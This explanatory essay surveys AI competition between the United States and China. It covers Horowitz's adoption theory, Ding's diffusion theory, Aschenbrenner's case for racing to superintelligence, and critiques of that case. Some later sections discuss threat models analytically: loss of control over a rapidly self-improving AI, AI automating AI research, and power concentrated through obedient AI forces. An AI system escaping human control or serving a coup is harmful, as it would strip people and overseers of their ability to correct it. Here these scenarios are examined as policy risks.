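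Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a great deal of reorganisation. Britain invented them in 1918, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The Royal Navy was then the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and strike on its own, which would make battleships secondary, even though most admirals had built their careers on them. All three navies had similar technological opportunities between the wars, but the British were slow to adapt their command structure and doctrine, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*. Attachment to the battleship was one obstacle,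 and another was that the Royal Air Force, a rival service, controlled the navy's aircraft for most of that period.

Even after everyone knew how best to use an aircraft carrier, few countries managed to do so. Crews have to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

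Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its advantage, while the United States has kept its lead in carriers since the Second World War. An innovation that is hard to adopt can reward the first country to master it for decades. The case therefore counts against hurrying to invent, but a government could also read it as a reason to hurry to adopt.

### Why AI resembles electricity more than a weapon

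In the 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI with some adjustments. He had designed it for mature military innovations, which he defines as major changes in how a military fights, and in 2018 nobody had yet used AI to make such a change. He also limited the article to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as AlphaGo.

Like Dafoe, Horowitz treats AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a submarine. He calls it an enabler that can steer a drone, sort through video or advise a commander during a battle. The methods that tag holiday photos also helped the US military analyse drone footage in Project Maven. There is therefore no single date on which a country acquires AI, as there is for its first atomic bomb, and a country that leads in one use of AI may not lead in others.

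Horowitz expects a general-purpose technology to limit first-mover advantages, the benefits of reaching a capability before rivals, because so many customers will pay for it. Railways let nineteenth-century armies gather and move forces much faster. But merchants also wanted railways to ship goods, so dense networks soon covered many countries and no country kept a lasting military advantage from them. By contrast, few countries have copied stealth aircraft, which are expensive and very complex and have only military uses.

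Once rivals have the same technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it best. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power quickly. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won the Battle of France with a new concept of operations, now known as blitzkrieg. Such advantages can decide a war, although rivals can adopt the methods afterwards, as Prussia's did.

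### If military AI spreads, and if it doesn't

In 2018 Horowitz didn't predict how easily military AI would spread. He thought this would depend partly on the cost of computing power. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of hardware, but running the finished product takes much less, and people can copy it like any other software. It would also depend on how closely military uses resemble civilian ones. He described two possible outcomes:

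| | Military AI builds on commercial AI | Military AI stays exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| **How rivals obtain it** | They buy it, copy it or adapt their own companies' products | They steal it or work out how to imitate it |
| **First-mover advantage** | Hard to sustain | Potentially large |
| **Main competitors** | Many countries and companies | The United States, China and Russia |
| **Balance of power** | Gaps between militaries narrow | Leading powers stay ahead of the rest but may overtake one another |

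If military AI builds on commercial AI, countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. Militaries would have systems of similar quality, so they might compete on quantity again, with large numbers of cheap drones instead of a few expensive aircraft. Horowitz compares this to the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. He thinks the usual comparison with the space race fits less well, because only two governments took part and neither was mainly seeking commercial gain.

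Some military uses of AI have no close civilian equivalent. Horowitz's main example is an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Militaries also need stronger protection against hacking and deception than most companies do. If such systems matter most, only a few countries could build the most important military AI. If China's military developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States, or was more willing to use them, the balance of power in Asia might shift.

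Leading powers face a risk either way, because they tend to believe they are ahead until their failure to reorganise puts them behind. Horowitz worried that the United States would end up like the Royal Navy. Project Maven was easy to accept because analysing footage faster threatened nobody's status. By contrast, the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, might have done the work of piloted aircraft. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and instead bought a refuelling drone that supports piloted jets.

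AI appeals to middle powers because it replaces labour with capital. Australia, Canada and many European countries are rich but have trouble recruiting enough soldiers. They would gain most if commercial AI turned out to be good enough for military use. If it didn't, they would presumably have to rely on larger allies.

AI in 2026 has features of both outcomes. Companies build the most capable models, which should help the models spread, but few organisations can afford to train one. Horowitz warned in 2018 that such costs could help the rich get richer.

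States face pressure to race whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they will fear that a rival could gain a lead they can't close, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to move fast just to keep up. Horowitz adds that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments are likely to assume the worst. His account mainly changes the goal of the race, which for a sensible competitor would be to adopt AI well.

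### Ding's theory of diffusion through the economy

Horowitz starts from military organisations, while Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote with Dafoe about strategic technologies, starts from economic growth. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most sectors of its economy gains the most, usually over several decades. He rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

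Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the most celebrated science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, but computing spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding explains such differences mainly by skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own industries, and a few brilliant inventors can't replace them.

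Suppose all firms are the same size, and the best AI raises a firm's output by 10% while the second-best raises it by 8%. If 20% of firms in one country use the best system, its economy gains about 2%. If 50% of firms in another country use the second-best, its economy gains about 4%. The result would reverse if the best system were far better, so the theory is most convincing when competing models are close in quality.

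Ding and Horowitz agree that adoption matters more than invention, but they differ on whether the spread of AI would narrow the gap in power between states. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad, delayed and favour militaries with a strong industrial base in the technology. On this view, a middle power that can buy the same algorithms as the United States may still fall further behind, because it lacks the industry and engineers to use them as widely.

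Scholars who emphasize adoption also disagree about who is winning. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is considerably better at producing new technology than at spreading it. In his later work, Horowitz is more impressed by China's efforts to adopt AI.

### Against a dash for AGI

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, applied the adoption view to the contest with China in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The essay describes a Washington increasingly preoccupied with AGI. In 2024 a bipartisan congressional commission had called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many in US policy circles had come to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever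 built it first a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up.

Horowitz and Kahn object that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line would be. They expect progress to come in many steps across many kinds of AI. Even if some models prove transformative, their effects would depend on how people adopt them, as happened with electricity. Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes had no power outlets until many years later. No single company or country captured the electricity market or stopped others from innovating. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market through better production methods.

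They therefore want the United States to plan for a long contest. The government should train its employees to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and buy billions of dollars' worth of AI systems, especially for the Pentagon. It should also give university researchers access to computing power. Horowitz and Kahn don't ask officials to ignore AGI, and they acknowledge that some of these policies would bring it closer. They worry that the United States could build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of AI.

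They think China is closer to this approach. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. It adds that many Chinese data centres for AI reportedly stand unused, which fits Ding's doubts about how well China spreads technology. Alibaba, however, has a roadmap to superintelligence, so at least some Chinese companies are aiming at more than adoption.

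Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, took a similar view of the military contest in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He disputes the label "arms race" because AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and he sees a competition over which military's culture can adopt the technology. The percentage shows that the Pentagon was not in a spending race, but it excludes spending by private companies, which matters if they are the ones racing.

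Horowitz and Kahn argue that adoption is hard, citing estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. These estimates partly support the claim, but companies normally have many failures when they experiment with a new tool, and better tools may fail less often.

The essay's description of the technology is out of date. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the leading models still reasoned shallowly and had trouble applying what they learned to new situations, and that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. By late 2026 AI systems were completing long software projects and producing original mathematics. The argument about adoption doesn't depend on that description, but Horowitz and Kahn were confident there was time for a marathon partly because of it.

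### How haste puts unreliable systems into the field

A military that takes adoption seriously can also adopt too early. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, examines this danger where it would be worst, in nuclear forces. He describes three stages that a technology often goes through:

1. People expect more of the technology than it can do. They trust it too much and stop looking for its errors, a tendency called automation bias.
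2. Disappointment or accidents make people trust it less, while the technology keeps improving. They now use it less than they should.
3. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

In an experiment that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than those without the aid, missing events that it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, similar overconfidence in the software that identified targets for American Patriot missiles contributed to deadly attacks on friendly forces. Too little trust can also lead to deaths. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available, which probably made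 their army less effective.

Algorithms that warn of nuclear attacks would be especially easy to trust too much, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from and engineers would have to train them on simulated data. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. An officer using a more impressive system might be less inclined to doubt it.

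Horowitz expects the greatest risk of accidents when AI improves at a moderate pace and enthusiasm is high enough for militaries to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Faster progress may make accidents with any given system rarer, while with slower progress militaries will probably see that AI isn't ready and wait. Racing makes premature deployment more likely, since a military that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy before it has finished testing. Rapid progress might still prolong the danger by replacing systems before operators have learned their limits.

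Horowitz gives reasons for doubting the worst predictions. Militaries want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, and they test them strictly. Dafoe similarly argues that companies have commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions. Some militaries have nonetheless deployed AI before they were ready to use it well. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* gives the example of Akashteer, an Indian air-defence system. India gained a short-term advantage by putting it into service in 2024, before fully settling its doctrine and procedures for using it.

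Horowitz thinks the risk a nuclear state accepts will depend on how confident it is that it could retaliate after an attack. A confident state has little reason to automate its nuclear forces, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may want machines that respond faster, or that can respond after its leaders are dead. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to automate for this reason. Autocracies may also accept more risk, because algorithms would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. If he is right, a state that makes its rivals doubt their ability to retaliate may push them into automation that endangers everyone.

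### Confidence-building measures

To reduce these risks, Horowitz proposes confidence-building measures. These are steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, such as sharing information, allowing inspections or agreeing on rules for military encounters. They are usually less formal than arms control and don't require the parties to trust each other in general.

One proposal is that nuclear states agree to keep a human in control of every decision to launch. They could still use AI to recognise patterns in warning data, but no machine could fire the weapons by itself. The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed this principle in November 2024. But Horowitz points out that the states most afraid of a first strike have the most reason to refuse such an agreement.

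He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would notify each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that a rival would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Horowitz thinks the original agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly. A new one would face an added difficulty, because nobody can tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is. He expects the new agreement to work best in peacetime.

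Sharing information about safety could also help a rival build better weapons, since more reliable systems are usually more effective. Rivals could most easily agree on measures that improve safety without adding capability, as the coded locks on nuclear weapons do. Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

Support for even modest commitments on military AI has weakened. About 60 countries endorsed the documents from each of the first two summits on the responsible military use of AI, but only 35 endorsed those from the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China was among the 35. The commitments are not enforceable and include points as basic as obeying the laws of war. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn 2026) attributes the decline mainly to worsening relations between countries,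 especially between the United States and Europe. It urges the middle powers, which created the summits, to continue them without worrying about how far the great powers take part. Middle powers could share what they learn about using AI safely, knowledge that many militaries lack as they deploy AI under patchy rules or none.

This would help middle powers avoid accidents of their own, but it can't calm a crisis between the two countries most likely to have one. Horowitz and Kahn also don't mean for confidence-building measures to slow AI development. They want to reduce risk while still letting states use the technology.

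### AI that does AI research

The strongest objection to Horowitz's account is that AI may not spread as electricity did, because electricity could not improve itself. Thousands of scientists, engineers and companies had to work for decades to make electricity useful. An AI system that can do AI research would do part of the equivalent work for AI, and may do it much faster.

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and a lab's progress becomes five times faster once its AI can do most of the research. By the time the second lab reaches that point, the first has made as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old speed. The second lab then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but the difference between the two labs' systems is five times as large as before. The first lab may also keep its best system for its own research. Horowitz expects commercial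 technology to spread because companies want to sell it, but it spreads less if a company gains more by not selling.

Horowitz anticipated part of this objection. In the 2018 article he allowed that AGI could be an exception if the first country to build it could lock in its economic or military lead. He thought this unlikely, because AGI would probably not arrive as a single event, and no country would be far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others caught up. In the 2025 essay he and Kahn answered the argument about self-improvement by saying that the race's finish line is unclear and that adoption is slow.

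The reply about the finish line is weak against this version of the objection. AI doesn't have to meet any definition of AGI to speed up AI research, and by late 2026 it was already doing part of that research at the leading labs. Even a gradual acceleration could widen the gap. Forecasts don't offer much reassurance either. In the 2026 article, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten.

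The reply about adoption is stronger. If an AI system designs a better submarine, a shipyard still has to build it and a navy still has to learn to use it. Generals would have to trust the system's advice and change whom they promote. AI can speed up some of this by writing software and training staff. But much of the delay in Horowitz's cases came from people protecting their status, and a more intelligent machine may well make them more defensive.

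However, some uses of AI require little reorganisation. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where AI acts on other computers and isn't slowed by factories or supply lines. AI research is another such use. The frontier labs are young, spend heavily on research and are used to changing how they work, all of which Horowitz associates with easy adoption. His theory therefore suggests that they would automate their research long before armies and ministries had learned to use the results. A lab's technical lead could then grow quickly while its country's power grew slowly, unless the lab or its government could turn that lead into power through software alone.

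## The case for racing to stay ahead and the case against it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a country could turn a lead in AI research into overwhelming military power within a few years. He made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. The Trump administration also wants the United States to win a race with China, but it mostly describes a race for markets and technical standards. Some objections apply to only one of these races.

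### A race to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to amount to billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons around the clock. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI produces decades of progress in a year or two, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would probably even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they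 could be used, but Fearon doubts this.

The coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and Horowitz would expect a country with better designs to need time for both. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would also automate factories and armies, so his argument depends mostly on robotics advancing almost as fast as software. He adds that the first superintelligent systems might win sooner, for example by hacking an enemy's forces to disable them.

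In 2024 he thought Chinese labs were well behind and the Communist Party had not yet "woken up" to AGI. He expected the Party to wake up once AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous sums. He thought China could then catch up by building data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

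Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. A country in the middle of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might need to stop for six months to check that it could still control them. It could do that with a two-year lead, but if the lead were only two months, it would probably press on for fear of being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it a few months before the other noticed. Cold War arms cuts were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If both had cut to zero, a few hidden warheads would have been decisive, and Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be similarly fragile. He would instead have the United States race until it was clearly winning, then offer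 China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

### A race for markets and standards

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction, reprinted by the think tank CNAS (2025), compares this to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. The administration wants to remove regulations, build data centres and power plants, and export American AI to allies. It also wants government agencies and companies to use AI more, because it believes growth comes from using it. The race the plan describes is closer to Horowitz's race to adopt AI than to Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence.

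The administration has so far done more planning than building. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By late August 2026, agencies had published a finished administrative product for seven of them and partly carried out 54. Most of the evidence of progress was guidance, funding calls and new programmes, and little new infrastructure was operating.

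American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues more fully for this kind of race. The consultancy fears that developing countries will build their economies on cheap Chinese chips and models and then have to follow Chinese rules. It therefore argues that the United States should compete on price and quantity as well as quality, and regulate lightly so that American companies can do this. The paper opposes most attempts to slow China down and suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful.

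Aschenbrenner, by contrast, called the chip controls "incredibly prescient". The two sides disagree because they have different races in mind. Every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival towards a decisive advantage if the race is for superintelligence, whereas selling chips is part of winning a race for market share. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either.

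American leaders kept using the language of a race in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who proclaimed in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bessent's argument is the most substantial of the three because it treats American leadership as a way of making AI safe.

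### What follows if a premise is false

The full case for racing has four premises: a lead matters greatly, the rival will not stop, a lead gives the leader time to work on safety, and a democracy should set the rules. The Action Plan relies mainly on the first and last, while Aschenbrenner's argument depends on all four.

If a lead matters less than advocates of racing think, American companies would still earn money by being ahead, but the country could tolerate losing a few months. *Against racing to AGI* argues that without a decisive advantage, the winner can't dominate the loser, who may catch up in time. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the winner takes all, because AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. This is good evidence about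 products on sale, but weak evidence about a model that a lab keeps for its own research.

If the rival would stop under an agreement, racing gives up an outcome both sides might prefer. If the rival isn't racing, the leader has time to proceed carefully. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But it argues that such certainty is implausible, partly because each side can influence what the other does.

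A lead allows more time for safety work only if the leader can keep it and is willing to use it for that purpose. Aschenbrenner himself thought American labs had such poor security in 2024 that China could easily steal their methods. Until the labs fix this, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research.

Willingness to use the lead to slow down may be the harder condition to meet. If the American lead is six to nine months, as David Sacks estimated, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up most or all of it. When the heads of leading labs asked for a slower pace that September, Trump and Johnson answered that the United States had to stay ahead. Their refusal suggests that leaders who value a lead highly will be reluctant to give up any of it, even for the purpose that was supposed to justify it. But they may have doubted that the danger was close, and one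 refusal doesn't show that every government would refuse.

*Against racing to AGI* sets out another safety argument for racing before rejecting the overall case. The argument is that a general slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers may need powerful systems to study and may need AI's help with the work. If this is right, it supports moving quickly to a certain level of capability and then pausing, but not racing past that level. A country that pauses still needs either a large lead or a rival that pauses too.

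The premise about democracy rests on a fear of permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police and soldiers who never rebel, and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent. He says he prefers democracies because he wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes, not because he is confident in their values. But if an American government would abuse the same power, an American victory would only change who the dictator was. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one, not that either would be better than both countries holding back.

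### Is the race a fiction?

Some critics deny that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, and warn that claiming they are may start such a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Either might encourage developers to neglect safety, or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI and companies' competition for scarce researchers. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

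Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger position in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

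An article in Transformer, based on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives the evidence in more detail. China's AI Plus Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. American companies have profited from talk of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars from the government for the company. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner now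 runs a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he stands to gain from the rapid construction he recommended.

These interests are a reason to check the claims but don't make them false. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Still, the documents make it hard to believe the Chinese state was openly committed to a race for superintelligence in early 2026.

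Aschenbrenner could accept most of this, since he also thought the Chinese leadership had yet to take AGI seriously. He mainly disagreed with these critics about what would change that. He expected Chinese leaders to take AGI seriously as AI advanced, whatever Americans said, while the critics believe American words and policies could lead them to do so. They could both be right, in which case softer language would at best delay a race.

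There is little direct evidence that the rhetoric has this effect. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it describes a plausible way the rhetoric could do harm.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, citing policy as well as language. The United States began sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022. China later restricted exports of critical minerals, and Huawei set out to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain at home. This is better evidence that American actions provoke Chinese responses, but China responded by seeking independence in chips, which it would want even without any interest in superintelligence. Triolo also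 recalls Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Paul Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the idea of an AI arms race misunderstands the risks of AI and adds new ones. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that military competition in AI meets the usual definition of an arms race, but still thought it could reduce safety by tempting militaries to field systems they had not properly tested. Competition can therefore be dangerous even if "race" is the wrong word for it. A military may cut its testing short because it fears falling behind, even if its spending on AI is modest and its rival has no plan to overtake it.

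### How racing could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care most about survival. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing a mistake. A country that raced would have to get past three dangers, one after another.

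The first risk is war between great powers. If an American project would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to stop it. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking, might look less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and America loses its main reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need enormous data centres and huge amounts of electricity. Or China might expect to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because the American lead won't last if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

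A country that avoids war could still lose control of the AI it builds. To provide a decisive advantage, the AI has to surpass every rival AI and every army. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a very rapid jump in capability, because gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But a rapid jump also leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may fail on a much more capable system. Losing control would be especially dangerous with a system that can defeat a superpower. Racing increases the risk by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

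The last danger is concentrated power at home. Whoever directed the system, whether a company, the head of a project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A coup would be far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A hurried, secret project would also give the public and Congress little chance to set limits beforehand. Aschenbrenner hopes that the founders' system of checks would survive, but he doesn't explain how it would restrain someone whose army always obeys.

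Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint, so they consider the race a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma others take it to be.

### What the self-defeat argument needs

The argument is aimed at people who expect a decisive advantage. It has much less force against the Action Plan, since a government can want the world to run on American chips without expecting such an advantage. But the same companies use the same data centres to compete for customers and to pursue superintelligence, so policies meant for one race also speed up the other.

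War may also be less likely than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially if politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He hopes to prevent an attack by offering China a deal once it can't win, but that is also when China would have the most reason to attack.

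Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on both governments understanding the stakes. They say that if China doesn't, the United States has no reason to race. This overlooks the possibility that a government races now because it expects its rival to understand the stakes later, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner recommended. Such a government might gain a long lead, but it would still risk war when its rival realised how far behind it was.

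A more serious difficulty is that governments may overlook the risk. If leaders believe superintelligence would bring dominance and that their own engineers could control it, they will want to build it even if the rival holds back, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues accuse the Trump administration of showing little concern about control. The Action Plan does call for research on controlling AI and understanding how it works, but it doesn't make progress in AI conditional on the results.

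Finally, each side has to be able to check that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect checks would be enough. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

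This low threshold depends on their payoffs. Suppose a more confident government values racing alone at 8 and a race between the two at 4. Holding back is still worth 10*p*, but racing is now worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* exceeds two thirds. The two governments would still be in a stag hunt, but they would need much better evidence about each other. Katzke and Futerman expect huge data centres to reveal a project, but they admit that more efficient algorithms or training spread across many sites would make it easier to hide.

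### What if the leader stops alone?

Supporters of racing can reply that, without an agreement, a leader who stops may hand the lead to someone less careful. An example from Katzke and Futerman supports this reply. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It also considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would then build, even though it would be risking human extinction.

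The result depends heavily on how much the government fears defeat. Suppose a Chinese project has a 30% chance of losing control and otherwise leads to Chinese dominance. If the United States considers that dominance half as bad as losing control, the expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 13%, and building still looks better. If it considers dominance a tenth as bad, the loss falls to 7.4%, and holding back is better. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view of such choices. Discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

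The example also assumes that building first removes the danger from China. If American racing makes China more likely to build, and the American system doesn't stop it, the United States faces both risks. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the example's result, because holding back would then be safer than accepting a 10% chance of disaster. The reply is therefore a good argument against stopping unconditionally, but a much weaker one against trying to slow down together.

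The worry about less careful developers is still reasonable. Rendall and colleagues point out that when several actors judge for themselves whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If the careful ones withdraw, the others will make more of the decisions. But every competitor can use this argument to justify continuing, and most will believe they are the careful one. The argument also supports staying close to the front more than going as fast as possible.

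A leader can reduce the risk without stopping unilaterally. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also propose that a leader promise to hold back as long as its rival does. If the rival refuses, the leader can carry on, having lost little except the time spent negotiating.

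## Would the first to build advanced AI keep its lead?

How much a leader gives up by pausing depends on how long its lead would otherwise last. Aschenbrenner expects the first country whose AI can do AI research to pull steadily further ahead, until nobody can resist it. Horowitz expects rivals to obtain similar AI before long, so the advantage would go to whoever adopts it best. Both could accept that the United States led by some months in 2026, but they disagree about whether that lead would grow and how much it would matter.

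So far, followers have released comparable models within months of the leaders, which supports Horowitz. The information outsiders have about research inside one leading lab gives more support to Aschenbrenner.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

The value of a short lead depends on how smoothly AI improves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two extremes. In one, capabilities improve gradually as developers spend more on computing, so a country that is slightly behind has slightly worse AI. In the other, capabilities jump, and a small lead could be decisive. "Spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a narrow field such as cybersecurity and ordinary elsewhere, falls between the two.

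The paper uses military planning to show how a small difference in AI ability could matter a great deal. Suppose country A's AI can reliably foresee the consequences of a plan eight steps ahead, and country B's can foresee them ten steps ahead. A would fall into a trap at the ninth step that B would foresee.

Pruet and colleagues also observe that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first developer to reach one important threshold will probably be the first to reach many. Its lead would be broad but might be short, since the second developer might pass the same thresholds a few months later. Pruet and colleagues don't say whether a long or short lead is more likely. They treat the question as one of the largest uncertainties in international security and ask AI companies to help reduce it.

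### How far behind are the followers?

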